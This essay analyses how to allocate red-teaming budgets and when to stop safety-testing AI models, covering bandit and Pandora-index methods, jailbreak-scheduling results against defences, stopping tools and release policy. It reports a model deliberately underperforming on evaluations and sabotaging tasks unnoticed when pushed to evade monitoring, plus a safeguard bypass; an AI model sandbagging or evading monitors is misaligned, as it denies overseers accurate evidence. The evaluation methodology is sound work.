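### Many failures or one serious flaw

Thompson sampling is a method for bandit problems, in which every pull of an arm can pay. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, apply two other bandit methods to red-teaming, with ten attack styles as the arms. They measure performance by regret, which for T attempts is

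T × μ* − (expected total reward)

where μ* is the average reward of the best style. Every success counts towards the total, including the fiftieth success with the same style. Pandora, by contrast, keeps only her best prize.

The best way to divide a testing budget can differ greatly between the two aims. Suppose a team has 100 tests, and each test finds a failure with probability 0.50 in prompt injection and 0.01 in biology. The team would find the most failures by running all 100 tests on prompt injection, which gives 50 on average. Moving 20 tests to biology lowers the expected total by 9.8. But if all the prompt-injection failures have the same cause, one fix repairs them, and the remaining 80 tests are practically certain to reveal that cause. The 20 biology tests have an 18% chance of finding at least one failure, which could be far more serious.

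Thompson sampling explores, but it quickly shifts tests away from categories where failures are rare. Suppose prompt injection has produced 5 failures in 10 tests, and biology, the only other category, has had one clean test. The next test then goes to biology 27% of the time. If biology had ten clean tests instead, that would fall to 0.6%. Yet if the model has a biology flaw that shows up in 2% of tests, ten tests would all come back clean 82% of the time.

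Severity doesn't affect the draw in CART, because f counts a trivial failure and a catastrophic one equally. CART does give each finding a risk score from 0 to 5, which helps reviewers decide what to look at first. But this score couldn't represent the losses in the four-category example, where a biology flaw causes 100 times the loss of a prompt-injection flaw. With the weights used in the experiments, the least and most severe failures differ by 1.4 points if they are otherwise identical.

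Multiplying each draw by the loss would account for severity, but it can make the search spend too many tests on high-loss areas. After k biology tests with no failures, the average draw is 1/(k + 2). Multiplied by a loss of 20,000, it stays above prompt injection's 0.5 × 200 = 100 until biology has had 198 clean tests. This happens because the method starts by assuming that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is unrealistic for a rare flaw. A bandit method that accounts for severity therefore needs a sensible prior, just as the index does.

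Old failures also still count after a repair. If the developer fixes the prompt-injection flaw after 5 failures in 10 tests, it takes 60 more clean tests for the category's average draw to fall to that of biology after 10 clean tests. A developer that makes repairs during testing should therefore reset the counts. CART doesn't have this problem because it tests an unchanged model within a run.

Exploration also uses up attempts. Ziakas and colleagues compared their methods with Atoxia, an earlier system that prepares its attacks on another model and doesn't adapt to the target. Against GPT-4o, Atoxia succeeded on 48.2% of harmful requests with one attempt each, while the bandit method that explores most systematically succeeded on 29.8%. With ten attempts each, the bandit method succeeded on 93.3% and Atoxia on 82.4%. These figures probably overstate real harm, because any answer that contained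 none of a list of refusal phrases counted as a success.

### Ordering attacks under a small budget

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) has an aim much closer to the Pandora problem's. The goal is to maximise the chance of at least one success on each harmful request, so further successes on the same request have no value. The tester may try up to five attacks per request, from a fixed library of 30, and stops at the first success.

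The study compares four ways of ordering the attacks. The simplest sorts them by their success rate on 50 earlier requests. Pandora's rule gives the same order if every attempt costs the same, every success is worth the same, the outcomes are independent, and the old success rates are used as the probabilities. The only difference is that the tester always continues to the fifth attempt if nothing works, whatever the attempts cost.

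Another method adds semantic guidance by having GPT-4o rank the attacks based on the request, the historical rates and short descriptions of the attacks and the target. A third uses Thompson sampling, starting from the historical rates and updating them after each request. The last method combines history, semantic guidance and feedback. The table gives the percentage of requests on which GPT-5.2 failed at the first attempt and within five attempts, without an added defence and with each of three defences.

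| Defence | History only | History and guidance | History and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43 / 78 | 44 / 80 |
| Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25 / 62 | 39 / 67 |
| SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26 / 55 | 28 / 55 |
| LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 35 |

The benchmark has only 100 requests, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better than another. The gaps are larger where a defence has made past results a poor guide to which attacks will work. With LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens for harmful content, the attack with the best record fell out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked attack became the most effective. A tester who relied on the old ranking succeeded within five attempts on 19% of requests, compared with 35% for the method that combined all three signals.

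Feedback can lower the success rate when the history is already accurate. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the historical order succeeded at the first attempt on 92% of requests, while Thompson sampling succeeded on 86% because it sometimes tried a worse attack first. But a developer may have no useful history for a new model with new safeguards. Without history, random ordering succeeded within five attempts on 19% of requests to GPT-5.2, guidance alone on 55%, and feedback alone on 64%. Combining guidance with feedback gave 61%, which was no better than feedback alone.

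Guidance can also use more tokens than it saves. On GPT-5.2 without an added defence, the combined method reduced the tokens spent on attacks from about 3,500 to 2,400 per request, but its ranking model used about 11,900. About 90% of the ranking model's input was cached, which lowers the price considerably. Thompson sampling saved as many attack tokens without a ranking model, and its success rate within five attempts was only two percentage points lower.

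The study supports updating probabilities as results come in, which a Pandora-type index can also do. Its results are little help in choosing between cyber and biology, because it counts all successes equally and the attacks are alternative routes to the same goal. The schedulers also update only between requests. If the first attack on a request fails, the tester tries the next attack in the list, even if the failure suggests that similar attacks will fail too.

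### Estimating how long a jailbreak takes

Some methods use the budget for measurement rather than to find as many failures as possible. In *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), Feldman and Romano introduce DAPRO, which divides a budget among multi-turn conversations. Continuing every conversation until a jailbreak succeeds would use too much of the budget, and a well-protected model might never be jailbroken. If a conversation is stopped after ten turns without a jailbreak, the team learns only that a jailbreak would take more than ten. Averaging the number of turns over only the conversations that ended in a jailbreak would therefore make the model look easier to break than it is.

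Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, had already studied a simpler case, the number of answers a model generates before an unsafe one appears. They use survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times such as the life of a machine part. Their method divides the sampling budget among prompts and gives each prompt a lower bound on the waiting time, with a guarantee on how often such bounds are right.

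*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), a follow-up to DAPRO, shows how such a guarantee can still hold with early stopping. Tasks arrive one at a time, and before each one the method predicts an upper limit on the number of steps the agent will need. It then runs the task up to that limit with a known probability and otherwise skips it. A miss, where the agent needs more steps than the limit, counts for more if the task was unlikely to run. For example, if a team runs each of 1,000 tasks with probability 0.2 and observes 6 misses, each miss counts as five, so the estimated miss rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

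The probability of selecting each task can vary, which lets the method put more of the budget where an observation would improve its limits most. The probabilities can't be too low, because a single miss on a task selected with probability 0.01 would count as 100 and make the estimate very noisy. The method also fills in a predicted chance of a miss for each skipped task, with a correction that averages zero even if the predictions are poor.

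In tests on fixing software bugs, retrieving medical documents and following instructions, the method's limits held for close to the intended 90% of tasks. Uncorrected predictions held for too few tasks, and a simpler correction set the limits needlessly high. The tests covered only useful tasks, but Maor Lotan and colleagues say the method could also estimate how many steps pass before unsafe behaviour. They caution that the guarantee is not a complete certificate of safety.

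The guarantee holds only on average over all tasks, so the limits can be unreliable for rare dangers. If 2% of the tasks concern biology, the limits could be wrong for every one of them while the overall error rate stayed below 10%. A red team would need a separate guarantee for biology, which takes many more biology tests than an average guarantee does.

Choosing tests at random with known probabilities lets a developer estimate how common failures are, which it can't do from CART's results. To find many failures as well, it could reserve a fifth of its tests for random selection, steer the rest towards likely failures, and estimate failure rates only from the random fifth. It would find somewhat fewer failures than if it steered every test.

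### What a fair comparison would involve

No known study compares a Pandora-type index with these methods, or with equal allocation, on a red-teaming task. Comparisons of attacks show how easily differences in budget can distort such a test. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a plain success rate counts an attack that took 500 optimisation steps the same as one that took a single step. *MT-JailBench* (2026) finds that multi-turn attacks differ greatly in how much they depend on extra retries and restarts, so a higher success rate may just reflect more searching.

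Methods need to be compared at equal budgets, but their ranking can change with the size of the budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) ranked eight attack methods against five models while varying the number of calls to the model. One method, PAIR, ranked last with a single call, third with five and sixth with 100. A comparison of allocation rules should therefore cover several budgets and count each rule's own overhead towards its budget, including running any model that does the ranking.

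Equal allocation also needs a definition, because it can mean equal money or an equal number of campaigns in each category. In the four-category example, one campaign in each category costs 210. Splitting the same 210 equally gives each category 52.5, which buys five prompt-injection campaigns, one cyber campaign, and nothing in sabotage or biology. If every flaw gets fixed and campaigns never miss one, the equal split of money has an expected benefit of 300, while one campaign per category has an expected benefit of 900. An index would therefore look impressive compared with an equal split of money, but it might add almost nothing over one campaign per category.

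All the rules should use the same testers or Challenger, because differences between Challengers could easily hide differences between rules. They should also start from the same costs, probabilities and losses, estimated from models outside the experiment. The most suitable version of the index is one the team recalculates after each result, as in Bayesian optimization. Thompson sampling should run once with failure counts and once with losses included. Comparing each rule with the best possible plan would show how much that rule could improve.

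The experiment needs models whose flaws the researchers already know. Otherwise, it could not count the flaws missed by a rule that never tests biology. Suppose one rule finds a biology flaw in 50% of runs on flawed models and another in 30%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 90 such runs per rule. If only 2% of models have the flaw, researchers would have to test about 4,500 ordinary models per rule to get 90 flawed ones. They could test far fewer by planting flaws, for instance by weakening a safeguard, and then weighting the results to match realistic frequencies. Some planted flaws should affect several categories at once and others only one, because the index assumes that categories are independent.

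The choice of score can determine which method performs best. Counting failures favours bandit methods, while counting only the most serious flaw favours Weitzman's index. Researchers should define the losses before the experiment and report results separately for each aim a developer might have: finding the worst flaw, reaching a release verdict on a small budget, or fixing every flaw. They should also report how often each rule finds rare, severe flaws, since a rule can have a good average score without ever looking for them.

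Finally, the researchers should repeat the experiment with inaccurate inputs, such as a 0.004 chance of a biology flaw when the true chance is 0.02. A rule that performs best only with accurate probabilities would be of little use to a developer that can't tell whether the chance is 0.004 or 0.02.

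## When should testing stop?

With the best method for choosing the next test, a developer still has to decide when it has tested enough. Four stopping rules are worth comparing, and they can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

| Rule | Testing stops when |
|---|---|
| Pandora's rule | The worst flaw found is worth more than the index of every category still untested |
| Value of information | No further testing would improve the release decision by more than it costs |
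| Sufficient precision | The estimate of a failure rate is narrow enough, or has stopped getting narrower |
| Required list | The developer has completed every test on a list fixed in advance |

Under Pandora's rule, the reward comes from finding a flaw. But a developer about to release a model stands to gain mostly from releasing a sound one, and the index doesn't include that gain.

### The value of information for a release decision

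Suppose releasing a sound model is worth B, holding a model back is worth 0, and a serious flaw lowers the value of a release by L. If the chance of a flaw is p, an untested release is worth B − pL on average, so a developer that can't test should release only if p is below B/L.

Now add a test that costs c and always reveals whether there is a flaw. The developer releases the model after a clean result and holds it back otherwise, which is worth (1 − p)B − c. How much the test gains depends on what the developer would have done without it:

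- If it would have released the model, the gain is p(L − B) − c.
- If it would have held the model back, the gain is (1 − p)B − c.

In the first case, the test may prevent a harmful release. The net loss it prevents is L − B, because holding back a flawed model also gives up the benefit of releasing it. In the second case, the test may lead to the release of a sound model that would otherwise have been held back.

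With B = 1,000, L = 4,000 and c = 60, the developer's untested choice changes at p = 0.25.

| Chance of a flaw | Best choice without the test | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Release | −30 |
| 0.05 | Release | 90 |
| 0.25 | Either | 690 |
| 0.50 | Hold back | 440 |

The test is worth running if p is between 0.02 and 0.94. Its value peaks at 0.25, where the developer would be least sure whether to release the model without testing it. Above 0.25, the value falls because the test clears the model less often. If finding a flaw were valuable in itself, the test's value would keep rising with p and would be 0.50 × 4,000 − 60 = 1,940 at p = 0.50.

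A developer that can repair what it finds should test more. If a repair costs 300 and makes the model safe to release, the gain from testing rises from 90 to 125 (0.05 × 3,700 − 60) at p = 0.05, and from 440 to 790 at p = 0.50.

A test has no value for the decision if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it wasn't certain and applied strong biological safeguards anyway. Another test of the same ability would have helped with that decision only if some result could have led the company to relax the safeguards or hold the model back. The test might still have been useful for other reasons, such as preparing for the next model.

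### Two tests that are worthless separately

It can be a serious mistake to calculate the gain from each remaining test and stop when none is positive, although this is the obvious way to use these formulas.

Suppose a model has two independent risk categories, each with a 0.3 chance of a flaw that costs 4,000. A test in either category costs 60. Releasing the model untested is worth 1,000 − 2 × 0.3 × 4,000 = −1,400, so the developer would hold it back. One clean test raises the value of releasing to 1,000 − 1,200 = −200, which is still negative. The first test alone therefore can't change the decision and has a net value of −60. A developer that judges each test on its own would run none.

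But if the first result is clean, the second test can settle the matter. The developer always pays for the first test, pays for the second with probability 0.7, and releases the model with probability 0.49:

0.49 × 1,000 − 60 − 0.7 × 60 = 388

The same thing can happen with repeated campaigns in one category. If the chance of a flaw is 0.5 and a campaign catches only half of all flaws, one clean result lowers the chance to 0.33. That is still above the release threshold of 0.25, so the developer doesn't release the model and has wasted 60. A second clean result lowers the chance to 0.20, which is enough for release, and the two-campaign plan is worth about 20 after costs. The developer therefore has to compare whole plans, including what it would do after each result.

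### Taking a box unopened

Weitzman assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking its prize, which rules out releasing an untested model. Doval drops that requirement. In her main example, a student with offers from several schools can pay to visit a school and learn how good it is, but can also enrol without visiting.

With a single box, two numbers determine the best choice. One is Weitzman's index. The other is the *backup value*, b, the sure prize at which the searcher is indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened:

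c = E[max(b − X, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize X falls short of b. A searcher who already holds something worth less than the backup value should take the box unopened. If she holds something worth more than the index, she should keep it. If its worth is between the two, she should open the box.

The release calculation above is this problem with one box. At p = 0.05, the box holds 1,000 with probability 0.95 and −3,000 with probability 0.05. Its backup value is −1,800 and its index is about 937. Holding the model back is worth 0, which lies between the two, so the developer should test. At p = 0.01, the backup value is 1,020, which is above 0, so the developer should release without testing.

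With several boxes, the option to take one unopened can change the best order of search. In Doval's example, a student is choosing between two schools, and visiting either costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A has the higher index, 4 against 2.5, so Weitzman's rule starts there. But if the student may enrol without visiting, she should visit B first. If B is worth 0, she enrols at A unseen, and if B is worth 3, she visits A and takes the better school. This plan is worth 2.625 on average, compared with about 2.56 for visiting A first, because it saves her the cost of visiting A when B is worth 0.

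Doval then adds school C, which is worth 10 with probability 0.05, 1.5 with probability 17/60, and otherwise nothing. The student should visit C first, then B if C is worth nothing or A if C is worth 1.5. No fixed ranking of the three schools can produce both orders, and Doval proves that no index is optimal for this problem in general.

The best policy is NP-hard to find, but it has a fairly simple form. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that some optimal policy has at most two phases. In the first phase, the searcher opens boxes in a fixed order, and she plans to take one particular box unopened if no earlier box holds a prize above the threshold set for its place in the order. If she finds such a prize, she moves to the second phase, where she follows Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes and no longer considers taking one unopened.

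The three schools fit this description. The first-phase order is C and then B, and A is the school to take unseen. If C is worth nothing, the student stays in the first phase, but if C is worth 1.5, she switches to Weitzman's order, in which A comes before B. Finding the first-phase order is the hard part. Once the searcher knows it, she can calculate the thresholds quickly. Beyhaghi and Cai give a method for finding an order that comes as close to the best value as she likes, as does *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, but getting closer takes more computing time.

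*Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) gives a later method that uses much less computation. In it, a buyer wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of inspecting. For each item, the buyer calculates a probability from that item's own figures and tosses a coin weighted by it. The result decides whether the buyer commits to never taking the item without inspecting it or to never inspecting it. The buyer then follows Weitzman's rule, and the expected total is at most 4/3 of the minimum. The method also extends to choosing sets of items, such as the cheapest links that connect a network.

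### A release accepts every category at once

In Doval's example, a student who enrols at school A without inspecting it is unaffected by any flaws in school B. A developer who releases a model exposes users to its flaws in every category, whether or not anyone tested for them, so taking one box unopened is a poor description of release.

*Attributes* (Klabjan, Olszewski and Wolinsky, 2010) studies a problem closer to safety testing than Weitzman's. An agent must accept or reject a whole object, whose value is the sum of several independent attributes. Before deciding, she can pay to learn the value of any attribute. If she accepts, she gets all of them, including those she never checked. If the object were worth only its best attribute, the problem would be almost the same as Weitzman's.

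They show that choosing attributes one at a time can fail here too. Suppose, with invented numbers that meet their conditions, that rejecting the object is worth 0. One attribute is +100 or −100 with equal probability and costs 12 to learn. Three others are each +90 or −90 with equal probability and cost 8 each. If the agent could learn only one, she should choose the large one, which is worth 50 − 12 = 38, against 45 − 8 = 37 for a small one. After that, no single small attribute can change her decision, because 90 can't outweigh 100, so she stops. But learning all three small ones instead is worth 67.5 − 24 = 43.5.

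Klabjan and colleagues find an index for one special case. The object has two attributes, each distributed symmetrically around its average, and rejecting the object is worth exactly as much as accepting an average one. The index then follows Weitzman's formula, applied to how far an attribute is from its average. The agent first learns the attribute with the higher index. She accepts the object if that attribute is above its average by more than the other attribute's index, rejects it if the attribute is below its average by more than that index, and otherwise learns the second attribute too.

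Risk categories are far from symmetric, because a clean biology test makes a release slightly more attractive while a biology flaw makes it a disaster. The special case therefore doesn't give developers an index. For larger problems, Klabjan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find the best set of attributes to learn.

A developer with four categories can compare all the plans. Suppose that, in the example, a release is worth 1,000 before losses, flaws can't be repaired, and releasing a model with those flaws causes the losses previously counted as averted. The expected losses add up to 900, so an untested release is worth 100 on average.

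| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | 100 |
| Required list: release only if all four categories are clean | 280 |
| Run all four campaigns, then decide | 460 |
| Follow Pandora's order and stopping rule, then decide | 467 |
| Buy the test with the largest single gain until none is positive | 493 |
| Best plan | 506 |

The best plan is to test cyber, then sabotage, then biology, holding the model back after any flaw and releasing it if all three are clean. Pandora's rule puts these three categories in the reverse order, followed by prompt injection, which the best plan doesn't test. A prompt-injection flaw would cause a loss of 200, less than the 1,000 the release is worth, so finding one wouldn't change the decision.

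Judging each test on its own works well here. This rule means testing biology, then sabotage, then stopping, because by that point a cyber test alone isn't worth 40. The best plan starts with cyber, because a flaw there makes the other two campaigns unnecessary. But the difference is under 3%, whereas in the two-category example judging each test on its own loses everything.

The required list does badly because it holds back half of all models over prompt injection, which would be a strange policy if nobody could repair the flaw. If the flaw is easy to repair, a blocking test for prompt injection makes much more sense, and the plan that skips it looks careless because half of the models it releases have a known kind of flaw that nobody looked for.

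### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool for a narrower problem. Evaluators usually run a model on many tasks, several times each, and fix the number of runs beforehand. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that fixing the number can waste runs on results that are already clear and use up the budget before the harder cases are resolved. This waste matters more as tests get longer, and some evaluations of the strongest models now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

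The tool tracks a *credible interval*, a range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It stops testing a group of tasks when this interval is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide, or has almost stopped narrowing. Otherwise, the group runs to its full planned budget. The tool applies similar rules to repeated runs of a single task, so it can drop an easy task early and continue with the rest.

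Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each. Every evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. The average was 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous scores, because a pass-or-fail result carries less information than a continuous score. Stopping early would have changed the score by 0.6 points out of 100 on average, and by 2.2 points at most.

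These are large savings, but an evaluation with fewer planned trials has fewer to cut. The nine evaluations covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and none measured a dangerous ability or a model's resistance to attack.

Rare successes are the main danger for this kind of rule. If a model can carry out a dangerous task once in 200 attempts, an early run of failures looks like a precise estimate of zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of five percentage points in effect becomes a target of one.

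The nine evaluations never triggered this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, but with it, the tool ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. For this simulation, Pilditch set the safeguard to apply below 10% instead of the usual 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger it at the usual threshold, so an evaluator looking for rare abilities should probably raise the threshold.

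Even with the safeguard, testing can stop too early to detect the rarest dangers. In a simpler statistical model with independent trials and no prior information about the success rate, about 350 failures in a row narrow the interval for that rate to one percentage point. An AI model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail that many times in a row 70% of the time.

Pilditch distinguishes precision rules, which stop once an estimate is precise enough, from rules that stop once the evidence is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. A release decision is closer to the second kind. If a developer will release a model only when its failure rate is below 5%, an interval from 20% to 40% is enough to rule out release, but a precision rule would require more sampling because the interval is wide. An interval from 2.5% to 7% is narrow enough to stop under a precision rule, although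 the developer still doesn't know whether the failure rate is below 5%. If one success would be enough to show that a model has a catastrophic ability, testers can stop at the first one they confirm, without estimating any rate.

Expert red-teaming also violates one of the tool's assumptions, that the order of the trials carries no information. Skilled attackers choose tasks in response to earlier results, which Pilditch warns may invalidate the stopping decision. The tool is therefore best suited to fixed sets of tasks, where it can free computing power for work that needs more of it.

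### What companies and laws require

Company frameworks set conditions for release but mostly let the company judge when the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI's framework requires it to sufficiently minimise the risks of a High-capability model before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

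This procedure resembles a required list, since the group needs both reports before it can advise, but it doesn't exactly match any of the four stopping rules. "Sufficiently minimised" has no numerical threshold, so a red team can't use it to decide whether to run a third campaign after two clean ones.

OpenAI applied its standards to Astra before releasing it. On August 7, 2026, it determined that the model might have Critical cyber capability. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first determination.

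OpenAI released Astra after reporting that, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It added that most of this evidence came from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Those points may well justify the release, but the underperformance finding weakens any stopping rule that relies on poor results in capability tests, because if a model can hide an ability, tests may produce a precise and stable estimate of it that is far too low.

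OpenAI now applies safeguards at several points before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates three stages: research, where models run in sandboxes; internal deployment, which involves alignment tests and close monitoring; and external deployment. A company that works this way has to decide more than once whether it has tested enough.

The law is less specific than the companies about when to stop testing. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice under the Act commits its signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new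 frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a number of tests or a maximum chance of a flaw.

Requiring a test can change what the developer gains from running it. At p = 0.01 in the earlier example, a voluntary test has a gain of −30, so the developer would skip it. If the developer can't release the model without the test, the alternative is to hold the model back, so the test is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 60 = 930. The developer will run the test and be 30 worse off than if it had been free to skip it.

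That is a small loss in exchange for protection against a wrong estimate. If the true chance of a flaw is 0.05, the same requirement produces a gain of 90. On average, the gain at least offsets the loss if there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true figure is 0.05 rather than 0.01.

Completing a required list of tests shouldn't be enough to end testing, however. If the last test raises a new doubt, the developer can still ask what further tests would be worth.

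### What deadlines do

A fixed launch date is a problem for all of these rules. Pandora's order can fail badly when boxes have different deadlines. Qin and colleagues propose a replacement that guarantees half of the best achievable value, and they prove that no method can guarantee more if it must accept or reject each prize as soon as it appears.

Results a developer already has can also lose value over time. *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) covers searches in which inspections take time and prizes may lose value after the searcher has seen them. Red teams face a similar problem when training continues during testing, because a clean result on an early version is weaker evidence about the version that the developer will release. A campaign that finishes well before launch may need repeating, and the developer should include the repeat in the campaign's cost.

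For a developer that chooses tests by their value of information, a deadline can make the next test not worth running by ruling out the one after it. In the two-category example, testing is worth 388 if there is time for both tests. If there is time for only one, the developer should skip it and hold the model back, which is worth 0. Running both tests at once might get around the deadline. The developer would then always pay 120 for the tests, leaving 490 − 120 = 370, only 18 less than if it waited for the first result before deciding whether to buy the second test.

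If the developer instead moves the release date to wait for a test, and the delay loses 100 in benefits, the full cost of the test is 160 rather than 60. A single test is then worth running only if the chance of a flaw is at least about 0.053, up from 0.02. At p = 0.05, the test's net value falls from 90 to −10. A developer under pressure to launch can therefore have a legitimate reason to test less, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of delay.

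Precision declines more gradually. The width of an interval varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of trials, so a team that has time for only half the planned trials gets an interval about 40% wider. The team can still report that interval honestly, but it would be a mistake to loosen the target to fit the available trials and then call the result precise.

A required list is less flexible. If the release date arrives before the tests are complete, the developer must postpone the release or break its own rule, so the list needs to state in advance what happens if a test is unfinished. This default can matter more than the stopping rule. With two untested categories at p = 0.3, releasing on schedule loses 1,400 on average, while holding the model back gives up at most the 388 that proper testing would have earned.

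## What changes when release can be staged, monitored and reversed?

Pandora's search ends when she takes a prize. Releasing a model is less final, because the developer can still restrict access, patch it or withdraw it, and people keep finding flaws after launch.

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that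 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government then lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Withdrawal was quick but expensive, and the developer didn't choose it. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model. The report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, which every other model Anthropic tested could also produce, including much weaker ones. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown probably cost far more than the flaw would have. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw a model should plan for the cost.

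### Losses that a later fix can and cannot prevent

Shutting off access works only while the developer controls the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Taking a model off a public API, the interface through which other software uses it, ends the risk from outside users, but stopping a training run leaves a partly trained model that someone can still steal.

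Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is even harder to undo. Anyone with a copy can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Fable 5's classifiers divert requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, because a copy might reach the public without safeguards. If a model has explained to a user how to make a pathogen more dangerous, closing the account the next day doesn't remove that knowledge.

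For other harms, the speed of intervention matters. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs while the model works, so it may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after the harm, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns. Some API requests can trigger an alert but not an automatic pause. Anthropic requires all traffic on its strongest models to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests.

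Companies catch some misuse after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. A list of disrupted operations doesn't include those that went unnoticed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the losses monitoring prevents.

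### How monitoring changes the order of testing

If monitoring would avert part of a loss anyway, the benefit of testing before release is limited to the rest. Suppose that monitoring and later fixes would avert 90% of the losses from prompt injection, 50% from cyber, 20% from sabotage and none from biology, and that every flaw counts. These shares are invented, like the other inputs.

| Category | Expected benefit without monitoring | Share averted after release | Benefit left for testing before release | Benefit per unit of cost |
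|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Cyber | 200 | 50% | 100 | 2.5 |
| Sabotage | 200 | 20% | 160 | 2.7 |
| Biology | 400 | 0% | 400 | 4 |

Without monitoring, the ratios were 10, 5, 3.3 and 4, so prompt injection came first. With monitoring, biology comes first, followed by sabotage, cyber and prompt injection. Pandora's rule gives the same order when only the worst finding counts, but for a different reason. It puts biology first because finding a biology flaw is valuable enough that the developer can then stop testing. With monitoring, biology comes first because nobody can repair the damage later, and the developer should keep testing after finding a flaw.

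The match is a coincidence. Biology drops behind sabotage if monitoring averts more than a third of the biology loss, which is possible. OpenAI expects that a novice pursuing a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, monitoring has several chances to detect the misuse, and closing the account partway through could still prevent an attack. An expert who needs only one answer would be much harder to stop.

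Monitoring also reduces the total value of testing before release. After costs, the four campaigns are worth 460 instead of 690, and the prompt-injection campaign only breaks even. A developer that intends to publish the weights won't be able to monitor or withdraw the model afterwards, so the original ratios apply and all four campaigns are again worth running.

### Tiered access

A developer can give different groups the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would get access within days. Vetted defenders can get a tier called Daybreak Blue, with which Astra completes 92% of tasks that require a working demonstration of a software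 flaw, compared with 2.4% under standard access. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, it fully completes only 3.5% of requests even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also sets the model to refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 works similarly. The company gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. It also planned a tier for selected biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

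Each tier needs its own tests. On the public tier, a red team mainly attacks the safeguards, while on a trusted tier the greater danger is that someone steals an approved account or that a partner uses the model outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's list of threats includes both, and a campaign that only tries new jailbreaks would find neither.

A good record on the trusted tier is also weak evidence about the public one. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5, so their use doesn't test those safeguards. Trusted users have little reason to attack the model, so they are more likely to reveal accidental failures, such as an agent that deletes files or obeys instructions in a web page.

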